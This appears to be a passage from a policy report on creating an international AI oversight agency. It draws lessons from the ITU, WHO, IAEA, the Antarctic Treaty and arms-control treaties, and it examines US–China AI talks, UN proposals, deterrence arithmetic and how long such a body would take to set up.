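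Eighty-nine countries signed the new treaty in Dubai and 55 did not, including the United States, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union. No country left the ITU. Those that refused the new treaty remained under the old one, and engineers from both groups went on setting standards together. The drawback was that members operated under two sets of rules, and the ITU did not gain the authority over the internet that some members wanted it to have.

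The rivalry moved to the choice of leaders. Klein and Patrick describe the ITU's elections as increasingly contentious. In 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, defeated a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25 to succeed a Chinese secretary-general. The ITU elects its leader by majority vote, so no single government could leave the post empty the way Venezuela and Bolivia did at UNASUR.

Shared methods for testing AI models could hold an agency together in the same way, because companies would want test results that other countries accept. A limit on training compute would depend more on members agreeing. Phone calls still get through when half the ITU's members reject a new regulation, but if half an AI agency's members rejected a compute limit, their companies could keep building larger models, and the other members would soon question whether to keep to the limit themselves.

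### A way back for those who leave

In February 1949 the Soviet Union told the World Health Organization (WHO) that it no longer considered itself a member. The official reasons, according to a 1949 New Zealand government report held by the National Library of New Zealand, were that WHO was doing its job badly and cost too much. Most Soviet allies in Eastern Europe soon followed.

A Polish complaint about penicillin equipment resembles today's disputes over AI chips. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* explains that Poland could not buy Podbielniak extractors, American machines for making penicillin. Poland accused the United States of withholding them and WHO of failing to object. In 1950 WHO set up an expert committee on antibiotics, whose members knew they would face political opposition if they tried to spread the technology.

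WHO's constitution had no withdrawal clause, so its Director-General, Brock Chisholm, told the departing countries that they could not leave. WHO listed them as "inactive" members and kept billing them. *World Health Organisation*, a 1955 newspaper report in Papers Past, put the Soviet Union's unpaid dues at about $3.7 million, a large sum for an organisation whose working budget was still only $10.7 million in 1957.

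After Stalin's death the Soviet government decided to return to WHO. It did not have to apply again, and WHO accepted payment of a fraction of its debt. The United Nations' *The World Health Organization* records that Soviet, Albanian, Bulgarian and Polish delegates attended the 1957 assembly after an eight-year absence.

The next year's assembly met in Minneapolis at the American government's invitation, and the Soviet Union used it to propose that WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. According to *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a history of the campaign's early years, Soviet officials had prepared the proposal in private talks with other governments and WHO staff, and the committee examining it approved it unanimously. The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine, and an American doctor led the campaign for most of its final decade. Smallpox was gone by 1980.

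The International Labour Organization (ILO) lets members withdraw with two years' notice. Its delegates represent workers and employers as well as governments. In November 1975 the United States gave notice, complaining that Soviet-bloc unions and employers were not independent of their governments, that the ILO ignored abuses in some countries, and that members were using it for unrelated political disputes. A few months earlier the ILO had admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer.

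The United States left the ILO in November 1977. The ILO lost a quarter of its income and cut its spending by about a fifth. It also introduced secret ballots for some votes, which made it easier for delegates to defy their governments, and it examined labour rights in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. President Carter decided that the ILO had done enough, and the United States returned in February 1980. As a UN member, it could rejoin just by accepting the ILO's constitution again.

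The drawback of easy return is that governments have less to lose by leaving. The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and came back in 2003. It left again at the end of 2018, returned in July 2023 and announced two years later that it would leave a third time. WHO's leniency over Soviet debts was also unfair to poorer countries that had paid in full.

An AI agency would have less time to wait for an absent member to return. During the Soviet absence, WHO still fought malaria and tuberculosis in other countries. If the United States or China shut out an AI agency's inspectors for eight years, that country's companies could train several generations of models without inspection. The inspectors would then have to reconstruct what had happened, as the IAEA had to do in South Africa. Keeping the agency's cameras and chip records running during the dispute would help, but the departing government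 would have to allow it.

### Leaving the dispute out of the agreement

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British scientists landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

The Antarctic Treaty, which 12 countries signed in 1959, left competing territorial claims unresolved. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim by joining, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. This meant a British scientist could work beside an Argentine base without either government worrying that it was conceding territory.

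Having set aside the question of ownership, the members banned military bases and nuclear explosions and gave the original members the right to send observers to any station at any time. American observers inspected Soviet stations in 1964, when Soviet leaders would not have let them near a military site in the Soviet Union. Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but both sent delegates to Antarctic talks in New Zealand that June.

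The Antarctic Treaty works by consensus, the same rule that left UNASUR without a leader. The rule did less harm here because the members had no permanent secretariat until 2004, so they could disagree for years without leaving a post empty or a budget unpaid. But the rule also lets members block new measures. Russia and China have repeatedly prevented a related commission from creating large marine reserves around Antarctica.

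The Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims but did not end the dispute over them. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases so that the first person born on the Antarctic mainland would be Argentine, although under Article IV the birth could not strengthen the country's claim. Claimant governments have been able to leave the dispute unsettled partly because nobody was making money from the land.

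An AI agreement could borrow this method for Taiwan. A clause could state that taking part, or accepting inspectors, has no effect on any government's position on Taiwan's status. A freeze on the question of who should lead in AI is harder to imagine, because a country with better models could use the time to extend its lead, whereas Antarctic territory stays the same size while governments wait.

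### Rivals who talk in private

The IAEA's members included Cold War enemies, who at first clashed over its work. The Soviet Union opposed early safeguards as a Western scheme to control other countries' industries. In 1961 it also objected strongly to the choice of Sigvard Eklund, a Swede, as Director General. From about 1963 it changed course, mainly because it did not want West Germany to have the bomb. It came to support stronger inspections and the reappointment of Eklund, who served for 20 years.

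American and Soviet diplomats in Vienna regularly compared positions before Board meetings so they could settle many disagreements before the speeches began. Diplomats called the resulting preference for quiet compromise the "spirit of Vienna". In the early 1980s, when relations between the two governments were very poor, their officials also began holding private talks on nuclear proliferation about twice a year.

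This cooperation extended beyond the agency. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted South Africa preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. The test did not take place. IAEA inspectors later watched workers fill in the shafts at that site.

A dispute over Israel soon tested the agency. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the General Conference narrowly voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States stopped taking part in meetings and withheld funding while it reviewed its membership.

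Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, found a solution that did not require the Conference to reverse its vote. With the Board's support, he confirmed in early 1983 that Israel was still a full member with the right to take part. The United States accepted this and returned after about five months away, during which inspections had continued. American officials had wanted a reason to come back, because the IAEA was inspecting nuclear plants in dozens of countries where the United States could not easily do so itself.

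Private dealing works less well for the countries excluded from it. India and many other developing states complained that the United States and the Soviet Union were restricting everyone else's nuclear technology while enlarging their own arsenals. Private dealing also depended on the two superpowers' shared interest in having fewer nuclear powers, and each made exceptions. During the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan, so it gave Pakistan large amounts of aid despite strong evidence that Pakistan was building a bomb.

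### Expertise and independent income

Organisations with more than 50 staff have tended to last longer, but a small secretariat can also keep its organisation useful if its staff know the subject and can raise money. The International Bureau of Education in Geneva began as a private body in 1925 and became intergovernmental in 1929. It compared countries' school systems and held a yearly conference, and it had 15 member states when the Second World War began.

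The war made the conference impossible, but the Bureau stayed open. Its staff started sending books to prisoners of war, and in 1940 they began issuing postage stamps to pay for this work. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that they had distributed more than 600,000 books by the end of the war and organised "internment universities" in many of the camps. Membership rose to 20. UNESCO, founded in 1945, needed the Bureau's help to design its education programmes.

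The Bureau's neutrality had a drawback. In 1963 newly independent African countries demanded that the Bureau exclude Portugal from the conference over its colonial policies. The directors argued that excluding a member on political grounds would conflict with the Bureau's technical character, and that other organisations could take on the task. That neutrality could easily have looked like support for Portugal to people living under Portuguese rule.

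The Bank for International Settlements is a more troubling example. Seven countries founded it in 1930 to handle the payments Germany owed after the First World War, but those payments ended two years later. The bank turned to its second task, helping central banks work together, and funded itself from its earnings. When its members went to war with each other, it stayed open and promised to favour neither side. But some of its business helped Germany, and it accepted gold the Nazis had looted.

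In 1944 the governments meeting at Bretton Woods to plan the post-war financial system called for the liquidation of the Bank for International Settlements. Belgium's central bank governor went to Washington to defend it, and in 1948 the bank agreed to hand over 3.7 tonnes of looted gold. The bank still exists today. European central bankers valued its expertise and a place to meet away from politicians, and its independent income had kept it solvent. That income had also allowed it to keep serving Germany when several of its members would have wanted it to stop.

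An AI agency could charge for certificates or put a small fee on each advanced chip. A large member's refusal to pay would then do it less harm. But if most of the fees came from a few companies, the agency would have a reason to keep those companies happy.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has put these features to a hard test, beginning with its withdrawal from WHO. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of the decision, gave 22 January 2026 as the date of departure. On that day, CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) declared the process finished and said the American government had stopped all funding and withdrawn its staff.

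WHO still regards the American withdrawal as unsettled and describes the notice as "pending consideration" by its members. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current year, which it has not done. In May 2026 a committee of WHO's members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million was still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The committee thus treated the United States as a member in debt, much as WHO once treated the Soviet Union.

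This legal position allows a member to return, but it does not replace the lost money. Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* reports that the United States gave WHO $1.284 billion in 2022–23. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. However, CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the other members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%.

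Argentina followed the United States out of WHO, although it had never reserved a right to leave, and members disagreed about whether it could leave. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* reports that they compromised by taking note of Argentina's message and deciding that "no further action at this stage is desirable". This lets Argentina stay away without WHO accepting that it was entitled to leave.

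On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop taking part in and funding 66 more bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026)). They include the IPCC and the UN climate convention (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*). Such an order can immediately stop American officials from attending meetings, but leaving a treaty takes longer.

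| Body | What the United States decided | Formal position | Effect on money or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | To leave in January 2026 | The United States says it has left; WHO's members have not accepted this | Budget down 21%; nearly a quarter of staff laid off |
| UNESCO | To leave, announced in July 2025 | A member until 31 December 2026 | Loses about 8% of its income, by its own estimate |
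| UN climate convention | To leave, announced in January 2026 | Exit takes effect a year after formal notice | The order ends American funding and participation |
| IPCC | To stop taking part, announced in January 2026 | It has no membership treaty to leave | The order ends American funding and participation |
| ITU and IAEA | Not among the 66 | Still a member | No exit to absorb |

A narrow or scientific task did not protect these organisations. The IPCC only reviews research, and the order also covered a study group on lead and zinc. The ITU and the IAEA are technical too, but they do work the administration wanted. An American runs the ITU, where the United States competes with China over standards, and IAEA inspectors were the only outsiders with any prospect of checking Iran's uranium on the ground. The two bodies seem to have escaped because the United States would have noticed what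 it lost by leaving.

Notice periods have a mixed record too. President Trump first gave notice of leaving WHO in July 2020, to take effect a year later. Joe Biden became president before then and cancelled the withdrawal on his first day, as the United Nations' *United States of America* (2021) records. The notice Trump gave in January 2025 ran out while he was still in office. A year's delay gives a government time to reconsider, but voters can replace that government only if an election falls within the year.

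WHO's size and expertise have helped it survive so far, though with a smaller programme. An organisation that still depended on one country for most of its budget might not have survived. The International Refugee Organization closed in 1952 when its largest funder lost interest.

### Can a body that keeps everyone in act against anyone?

An organisation can keep its members by never doing anything they dislike. The veto stops the Security Council from punishing its permanent members, the education bureau would not exclude Portugal, and the Antarctic Treaty leaves the territorial dispute unresolved. An AI agency that worked only in this way might last a long time but never tell the United States or China that a company had broken the rules.

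Divided organisations have fared better when they could criticise a member but left punishment to others. After Poland's government banned the independent trade union Solidarity, an ILO commission reported in 1984 that Poland had violated labour conventions. Poland gave notice that it would leave the ILO, then cancelled the notice and stayed. The IAEA's Board has criticised Russia, which remains a member, and Iran was still in the NPT as of late November 2026 despite the Board's vote to report it to the Security Council.

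These cases suggest separating the protections that keep a powerful country in the agency from the work of monitoring it. The country could have a guaranteed seat, a say over the budget, and a veto over sanctions, but no power to stop an inspection or suppress a report. It might still leave over a critical report, but it could stay without fearing that the other members would vote to punish it.

This evidence is limited because Poland and Iran were not great powers, and Russia's case at the IAEA concerned nuclear sites in another country. The agency has never had to judge whether the United States, Russia or China was hiding a forbidden programme at home, because the NPT lets all three have nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to make that judgement about the United States and China from its first year.

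## Would the United States and China take part, and how fast could a body be set up?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to let an international agency judge its AI companies. By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to discuss AI's risks and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents. Many other countries want independent oversight, but the AI bodies they have created at the UN can only study and discuss the technology.

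### What the United States has said

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." That month the United States also voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, weeks after Trump had ordered the government out of 66 international bodies. Trump has since said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general.

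The Trump administration prefers voluntary rules at home. In September, Trump hosted American technology executives who signed an agreement. The Brussels Times article *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The Associated Press reported that this White House agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law requires the companies to follow it, and it gives other governments no right to check whether they comply.

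Trump sounded more open to rules after meeting President Xi Jinping in November. He said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He seems to object less to rules he negotiates with China, the only competitor he takes seriously, than to rules written by the UN's members. But he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, he will be reluctant to accept a limit on the size of models American companies can train.

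### What the talks with China have produced

Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The previous American administration met with China about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

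Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and each government published its own account of the agreements. The American fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It also says the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject AI throughout. Neither text defines an "incident" or says how quickly a government must report one.

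In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared methods would help each government test its own companies' models, but would not let either test the other country's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person taking part (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has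 explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen's 2026 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. The leaders put other promises in writing that day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes a declaration they approved with President Putin of Russia, which said that nuclear war "must never be fought". A written promise on military AI would at least have given other governments a text to hold the leaders to.

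Both governments said the AI dialogue would meet again by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it did. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that the leaders' support alone will produce "a channel rather than a process". The two countries also need agencies that can test models, agree on thresholds and balance economic interests against security, and that have the authority to act on what the talks decide.

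US restrictions on chips make the talks harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China objected. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological lead.

Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips that American rules still let it buy, because it was trying to build its own industry. If he is right, offering American chips might not be enough to win China's cooperation with an AI agency. A promise to relax the wider restrictions might still interest China, since Bessent also thinks its chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

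### China's organisation and Russia's doubts

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to share the technology, help poorer countries catch up and coordinate rules, not as an inspectorate. A year later, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

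Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). China also voted for the UN scientific panel that the United States opposed. It would probably join a worldwide body that offered technology to developing countries and gave Beijing a large part in designing it. China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which would be a much bigger step.

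Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely. He told Lenta.ru, in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that verification is "practically impossible", because governments may keep their best systems secret and AI has so many users and uses. He is a scholar and was not announcing policy, but the Russian government opposed supranational oversight of AI at the Security Council in 2023. Russia has few of the data centres an agency would most need to inspect, so the agency could work without it. But Russia could still veto any penalty that depended on the Security Council.

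### What exists or is proposed at the UN

The UN's newest AI body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly decided to create it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They review existing research on non-military AI and report once a year.

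The panel published its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, researchers and campaigners in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report covers opportunities as well as risks, and that it presents evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that had proposed such a panel.

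Accascina argues that the UN is focusing on the wrong part of the problem. It studies how AI affects societies but has no staff where companies build and test the leading models. It is too early to judge the UN panel's influence, but the panel would need the companies' permission to place staff there.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, want something stronger. Their initiative of September 2026 calls on companies to test models before deployment and accept independent audits, and on governments to set up joint reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to work towards an institution that would set standards, help with verification and convene countries when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to the Turkish news service Anews. The proposal does not settle whether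 inspectors could enter a company without permission, or what would happen if a government refused them.

In November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested they begin with common safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious accidents and near misses.

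Guterres's term ends before that year is over. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he planned to recommend the framework to his successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen.

Other countries at the Barbados summit wanted a share of AI technology as well as protection from its risks. They proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have some computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An agency that offered this would attract poorer countries, but someone would have to pay for the chips.

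| Body or proposal | What it does or would do | Power over a company training a new model |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Reviews research and reports each year | None |
| Global Dialogue | Brings governments and others together to talk | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Exchanges views; would carry warnings about incidents | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Would share technology and coordinate rules | None proposed publicly |
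| Norway and Finland's institution | Would set standards and help with verification | Undecided; possibly audits |
| Guterres's framework | Would set common safety measures and testing | Undecided; depends on what governments agree |

### Why would a state join, and why would it stay?

Small countries have the simplest reasons to join. They cannot test the leading models themselves, and membership could give them test results, warnings and perhaps some computing power. The United States and China have their own experts, so each would mainly want to know what the other is doing. Bessent says "dangerous" Chinese models are behind AI cyberattacks. If the American government believes this, it has a reason to want inspectors in Chinese laboratories, but China would expect the same access in return.

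A government may join for these reasons and still be tempted to cheat. Suppose it is considering whether to train a forbidden model in secret. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch it, *P* the cost of the penalty if they do, and *G* the gain if they don't. The government does better by complying if

*p × P > (1 − p) × G*

The left side is the government's expected penalty from being caught, and the right side is its expected gain from escaping detection. With a penalty of 20 and a gain of 10, the condition is 20*p* > 10 − 10*p*, so *p* must be more than one-third. Only the ratio of the penalty to the gain affects this threshold. Inspectors who would catch 40% of secret training runs could therefore deter this government, even though they would miss most of the runs.

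That result depends on the government believing that other countries will impose the penalty. If it puts the chance at one in two, the expected penalty falls from 20 to 10, and inspectors must catch more than half of all violations. If it puts the chance at one in ten, they must catch more than 83%.

The formula also assumes that a government caught cheating loses its gain. North Korea kept its plutonium after inspectors found the discrepancy in its declaration. A government could likewise keep using a forbidden model after inspectors discovered it, and nobody could be sure it had deleted every copy. A government that keeps its gain even when caught complies only if *p × P > G*. The last column of the table shows how much harder this makes deterrence.

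| Chance that others impose the penalty | Expected penalty | Detection needed if a caught state loses its gain | Detection needed if it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 20 | More than 33% | More than 50% |
| One in two | 10 | More than 50% | Even 100% is not enough |
| One in ten | 2 | More than 83% | Even 100% is not enough |
| None | 0 | Even 100% is not enough | Even 100% is not enough |

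An agency could therefore do more good by catching a training run in progress than by proving afterwards that it had happened. Stopping the run would keep the government from getting the finished model, so the easier of the two conditions would apply.

The size of the gain matters as much as the penalty. A government that thinks the winner of the AI race wins everything might value a secret lead at 1,000 instead of 10. Even if everyone believed in a penalty of 20 and a caught state lost its gain, inspectors would have to catch more than 98% of violations to deter cheating, which no inspectorate could promise. An agreement between the United States and China is more likely to last if both governments think a short lead would bring only a modest advantage, or that the model itself might be dangerous to them.

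The Security Council could not credibly threaten to punish either country, because both have a veto. But each country could threaten to resume its own forbidden training if the other cheated. This threat needs no vote, and the country carrying it out would lose little, since it would probably want to catch up anyway. The threat is strongest when the two countries are close in AI development, because a country that is far ahead has less to fear from a rival that resumes training. It is also crude, because a false accusation could lead both governments to abandon the agreement.

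This calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. Many governments don't want to build a forbidden model and would comply without any penalty. Some would worry about their reputation or about employees who might expose them. But these restraints are probably weakest when a government thinks its security is at stake.

A government that stays in the agreement also keeps receiving information about its rival, which it would lose by leaving. Similarly, the other members of the NPT would know less about Iran if Iran withdrew. For the United States and China, this information may be a better reason to stay than any benefit the agency could offer.

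### Start with willing countries, or wait for both powers?

The countries that want an agency could begin without the United States and China. Supporters of the Norwegian and Finnish initiative could agree on tests, report incidents to each other and train inspectors. They could let inspectors practise in their own data centres, which would show whether the methods worked before anyone tried them in the United States or China.

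Limits on how much computing the members' own companies could use would make less sense. Those companies build few of the leading models, so the limits would disadvantage the members while slowing development elsewhere very little. The members might have more influence over American data centres on their territory. But Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to Global Times. If he holds to that, new American data centres will be in the United States, where only the American government can admit inspectors.

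The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a fixed starting date can put pressure on a great power. After 65 countries had ratified it, the convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had no seat on the convention's governing council, and its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The Senate approved the convention five days before the deadline. China ratified it the same week, and Russia followed that November.

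Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty made the opposite choice. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. They include the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

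An agency can start without some of the great powers and still work if enough of the others join. China and France stayed outside the NPT until 1992, more than 20 years after it took effect. But the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted most of the treaty together and belonged to it from the beginning. If either had stayed out, it would have had little effect on the arms race that worried other countries.

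The Montreal Protocol of 1987 needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, but the countries that ratified it had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-damaging chemicals it limits. Members also had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. China and India joined in the early 1990s, after richer members agreed to help poorer ones pay for substitutes.

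An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on each country's share of advanced chips. But so much of the world's AI computing is in the United States that a two-thirds rule would probably let it keep the treaty from taking effect. Negotiators could avoid this by splitting the agreement. Testing and incident reporting would begin once a modest number of countries had ratified, while limits on training would take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified.

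A group of willing countries could end up representing only one side. If European countries and American allies wrote all the rules, China could bring its 28 partners into its own organisation instead. The group could reduce this risk by letting any country join on the same terms and asking Chinese experts to help design its tests before the rules were final.

### How long would it take?

The IAEA's Statute took effect about three years and eight months after Eisenhower's speech. The agency still had no working inspection system then, and its inspectors made their first visits in the early 1960s. The Montreal Protocol was faster. Formal talks began in December 1986, governments signed the protocol nine months later, and it took effect at the start of 1989. But countries report their own production and consumption under the protocol, so nobody had to negotiate access for inspectors.

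Negotiators began formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980. They made little progress on its most intrusive inspections until the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987, and the convention opened for signature in January 1993. It took effect six months after the 65th country ratified it in October 1996.

Ansari finds that the largest AI training runs double in size about every six months. As a rough comparison with the pace of AI, the last column of the table shows how much the largest run would grow at that rate while governments set up each body.

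| Agreement | First proposal or formal talks to signing | Signing to taking effect | Growth in the largest AI training run over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 15 months | About 18 times |
| IAEA Statute | 2 years 10 months | 9 months | About 150 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Almost 13 years | 4 years 3 months | Too long to project |

The growth may slow if companies run short of money, chips or electricity. Training a model with 18 times as much computing also does not make it 18 times as capable. Even so, a computing threshold written into a treaty on the first day of negotiations would probably be out of date by the time the treaty took effect. If governments met Guterres's one-year deadline, computing could still increase fourfold in that time.

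Governments can move quickly when they already agree. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it took effect that October. They had failed for five years to agree on a complete ban, and they succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which avoided a dispute over inspections. A quick deal between Trump and Xi would probably be possible too, if it covered only what each side could check for itself.

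### Ways to start sooner

A government can agree to follow a treaty before it formally takes effect, which lawyers call provisional application. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began this way in 1948 because governments did not want to wait for a larger trade organisation, and they kept applying it provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. In September 2013, Syria promised to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention at once, a month before the convention legally bound it.

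Provisional application is usually easy to end. Russia applied the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy investment and trade, provisionally for 15 years, then stopped in 2009 by giving notice. An American president might be able to apply some AI rules without waiting for two-thirds of the Senate to approve them, but the next president could drop them just as quickly.

Governments can also set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires staff and prepares for the work while countries ratify the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's commission, set up in early 1993, wrote procedures and trained inspectors, who were able to begin work within weeks of the convention taking effect. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force, but its commission has built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's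 nuclear tests.

For AI, such a commission could build a chip register, test monitoring equipment and agree on what counts as an incident without first settling every dispute about enforcement. But it could not enter a data centre without permission. The test-ban commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until its treaty takes effect, and an AI commission would probably face the same limit.

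A third shortcut is to agree on a short treaty and add the difficult parts in later protocols, as governments did for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research and cooperation but set no chemical limits. The Montreal Protocol added limits two and a half years later. It also let members vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. Members of an AI treaty with the same rule could lower its computing threshold as training became more efficient.

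The same approach has worked less well for the climate. The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding targets. The Kyoto Protocol added them for richer countries in 1997, but it did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. A short AI treaty could likewise lead to annual meetings but no limits if the great powers refused to join the protocols that followed.

Accascina suggests that the UN initially create his proposed testing unit without a treaty, as part of its current reforms and with help from existing UN bodies such as the International Computing Centre. The vote on the scientific panel suggests that the General Assembly could approve the unit over American objections. The unit would then have to persuade American companies to share their models despite the US government's opposition.

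If the United States and China supported a short treaty, applied it provisionally and let a preparatory commission start work, an agency could probably have staff and basic rules within two years. Its inspectors could begin by counting chips in declared data centres, well before secure chip meters were ready.
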